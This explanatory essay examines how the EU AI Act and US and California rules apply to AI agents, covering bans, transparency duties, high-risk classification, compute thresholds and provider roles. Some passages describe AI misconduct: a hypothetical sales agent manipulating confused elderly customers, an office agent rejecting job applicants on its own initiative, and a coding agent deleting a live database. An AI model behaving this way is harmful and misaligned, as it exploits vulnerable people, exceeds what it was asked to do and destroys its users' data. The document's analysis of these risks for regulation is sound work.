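Eight prohibitions in the EU's AI Act have applied since February 2025. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists a ninth, which applies from December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

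The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and says developers may need to build in safeguards. Suppose a company tells a sales agent to stop subscribers from cancelling, and the agent finds that confused elderly customers give up if it keeps changing the subject. Even though the company never asked for this, it might be in breach of Article 5 of the Act if customers suffered significant harm, because the article covers practices that have the effect of distorting people's behaviour as well as those that aim to. A telephone menu with hand-written rules could wear down the same customers without breaching Article 5, because it isn't an AI system, though consumer law might still forbid the practice.

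The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation, lists 2 December 2026 as the start of the marking rule for certain systems that were on the market before August.

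These rules apply to both the chatbot and the coding agent, although only the agent can delete files. A programmer who starts a coding agent knows it is an AI system, but strangers who read a change it proposes to a public software project may not, and it is less clear whether the agent "interacts" with them in the sense of Article 50. The rules don't apply to the credit scorer, because it doesn't talk to anyone or generate content.

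### High-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under existing EU safety law, as some medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and access to essential services such as credit.

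Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of their data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy and cybersecurity. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that companies lacked technical standards they could use to show compliance. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

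Most systems in use before the rules apply are exempt until their providers change the design significantly. Providers of agents often replace the model inside them, and it isn't obvious whether that would count as such a change.

Of the four programs, the credit scorer is the clearest high-risk case, if it is an AI system at all. The bank can't avoid the category by having a loan officer make the final decision. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, human involvement doesn't affect classification because it doesn't change what a system is for. The dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI therefore determines whether the bank has the Act's heaviest duties or none.

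The coding agent is outside the Annex III areas when it writes ordinary software, so the Act may impose much heavier duties for a program that only estimates probabilities than for one that can erase a company's files. It imposes no duties for the payment script, which could empty a bank account. The Act mostly grades systems by where people use them and whose safety or rights are at stake, rather than by their power to act.

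### Agents without a single purpose

A general-purpose agent can be used for an ordinary task in one request and a high-risk one in the next. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk category just by describing an agent's purpose as harmless.

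The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for a broad range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. The system would then be high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service wouldn't help if the provider's other materials promoted them, for example in a video of the system sorting CVs.

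Taken literally, the rule also applies to a chatbot without tools if its provider advertises it for every kind of work, because the rule depends on a system's generality rather than its agency.

Nannini and colleagues write that a company selling a general agent platform can either exclude uses in areas such as employment, credit and healthcare, both by contract and by technical means, or design for the strictest rules that might foreseeably apply. Technical exclusion is difficult for an agent that can run shell commands, because the same command may sort job applicants or files. The company could train the agent to refuse requests that mention hiring, but some hiring-related requests wouldn't mention it.

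Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the EU AI Act's rules. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission would treat systems whose outputs feed into one another's decisions as a single system. If one agent collects facts about job applicants and another ranks the applicants, both would be part of the same recruitment system.

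*Regulating AI Agents* welcomes the draft for providing "much-needed clarity". But the draft isn't binding, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Autonomy as a reason to regulate the model

The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closest to treating agency as a risk in itself. The strictest of them apply to models with "systemic risk", which means that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of the number of calculations is

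$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processed in training. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, well above it.

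The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it says the model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The smaller model could therefore come under the stricter rules if it proved very good at using a shell on its own. Its provider would then have to test it for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the code as requiring providers to assess the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also test how a model behaves with tools and a scaffold, because a model that answers questions safely may still do damage over a long series of actions.

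These duties belong to the model's provider. A firm that builds a coding agent on somebody else's model usually has none of them, even if its scaffold makes the model dangerous. Under Commission guidelines that Nannini and colleagues cite, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, which is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ calculations for the smaller model. Writing a scaffold and connecting a shell takes no training compute, so it doesn't make the firm a provider.

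### Coverage in the United States

NIST's framework has the broadest definition, but it has the weakest consequences because it is voluntary. It makes no legal difference to the company whether its payment script counts as AI under the framework. A duty could arise only from another source, such as a contract in which the company promised a customer that it would follow the framework.

For the coding agent, the more serious question is whether NIST's advice works. Osmond and Jego argue that the framework's approach to testing, which compares fixed outputs with known answers, fails for an agent that chooses a new series of steps each time. They overstate the problem, since a developer can let an agent attempt the same task hundreds of times and check the resulting files. Such tests can still miss a rare but disastrous command. NIST's definition of agent systems, which it wrote for a request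 for comments, doesn't create duties either.

California's definition has legal force only through the statutes that use it, and each statute adds its own conditions. The state's inventory law for high-risk automated decision systems, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces in its analysis of SB 1106, avoids the dispute over inference by covering systems derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The system must also issue a simple output, such as a score, that assists or replaces a person's decision and materially affects people.

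A credit scorer based on logistic regression is a statistical model, so the statute covers it whether or not it infers. The statute also excludes spam filters, calculators and databases by name, whereas the EU relies on a recital and non-binding guidelines to exclude simple software. But the inventory covers only systems that state agencies use or plan to use, which leaves out a private bank's scorer. It also doesn't cover AI agents as such, because the bill that would have added them failed.

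The chatbot and the coding agent also meet California's definition of generative AI, since both produce text that resembles their training data. Their developers must publish documentation about that data if they released the system in 2022 or later. AB 316, the 2025 statute on civil lawsuits, probably matters more for the coding agent, because a developer whose agent deletes a customer's database can't use the AI's autonomy as a defense. The statute would make little difference to the payment script, because few judges would accept that a list of fixed rules acted on its own.

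### Whether intended purpose and legal roles fit agents

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company's role is clear. Agents make all three assumptions harder to sustain.

The article opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A later version, with a second agent as its chief executive, did much better at Anthropic's offices. But in a trial at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and bought live fish.

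The losses were trivial, but the system's intended purpose throughout was to run a shop, and no one could have told from that purpose which of these things would happen. That purpose also would not have made the system high-risk.

Osmond and Jego make a sharper objection to the Act's roles, in which a provider develops an AI system and a deployer uses it. Suppose a deployer takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, runs it in a loop and gives it access to a live database. Osmond and Jego argue that the deployer has fundamentally changed the system and that the Act provides no clear way to assign responsibility for what the system does.

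That example is weaker than it looks because the company downloaded only a model. It built its own AI system by adding the loop and the tools, so it is probably the provider of the agent, even if nobody else ever uses it. This fits Nannini and colleagues' account, in which the model and the agent are separate and can have different providers.

The roles are harder to apply when a company changes a finished agent. Suppose a water company buys the coding agent and connects it to the software that controls its pumps. Annex III lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The water company would therefore probably take on the provider's duties.

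The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help in such cases. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. But the Commission's draft guidelines give every provider of a general agent a strong reason to specify that. The water company could then be legally responsible for an agent whose model and scaffold it has no right to examine. It could refuse to buy such an agent, which may be what the legislators wanted.

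Article 25 also doesn't apply to changes that make an agent more dangerous without making it high-risk. If a company gives the coding agent access to its bank account, the agent can do much more damage, but the company is still only a deployer and the agent isn't high-risk.

Classifying an agent by its intended purpose works least well when the agent itself chooses a high-risk use. Suppose a provider has clearly excluded recruitment from its office agent's uses, and a manager asks the agent to clear a backlog of emails. Some are job applications, so the agent ranks the applicants and sends rejections to the weakest. Neither the provider nor the manager intended the agent to do recruitment. A regulator could call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the European Commission's draft places misuse outside the intended purpose, so it wouldn't make the agent high-risk. The applicants might still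 be able to challenge the rejections under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions.

### The case for leaving agents undefined

Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left agents undefined. Legislators chose a technology-neutral definition of AI systems so that they wouldn't have to rewrite it whenever designs changed. Most agents have much the same design, a language model that can call tools, but the legal duties that apply to them differ greatly. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties. A category that covered both wouldn't help much in deciding how strictly to regulate either.

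On this view, the duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. The law firm Steptoe likewise concludes that duties depend on use and context, not on technical design alone. It adds that other EU laws can apply to agents, including those on cybersecurity, consumer protection and product liability. For example, the coding agent may come under the Cyber Resilience Act if its code goes into products with digital elements.

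This is a good answer to the claim that agents escape the AI Act because it doesn't define them, but it works less well for actions that are dangerous in any field. Replit's coding agent wasn't working in an Annex III area when it deleted a live business database in 2025. Risk management, logs and human oversight are obvious safeguards against such an accident, but the Act requires them only for high-risk systems. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so it couldn't use that power to cover coding agents in general.

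The Act may be too demanding for high-risk agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that the Act's accuracy requirement assumes a clear standard of correctness, which many agent tasks lack. For instance, two people could reasonably disagree about the best way to reorganise a program, even if both versions work.

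A separate category therefore isn't necessary to bring agents under the Act, and using one to decide which agents are high-risk would be a mistake. A better, narrower argument for the category is that legislators would need to define systems that can change things outside themselves if they wanted all such systems to have limited permissions, a record of their actions and a way to stop them. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of an agent's external actions, a concept that the Act's definition of an AI system doesn't contain.

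The European Commission calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies if needed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, met on 16 November and discussed two possible subjects for its advice, agents and AI companions.
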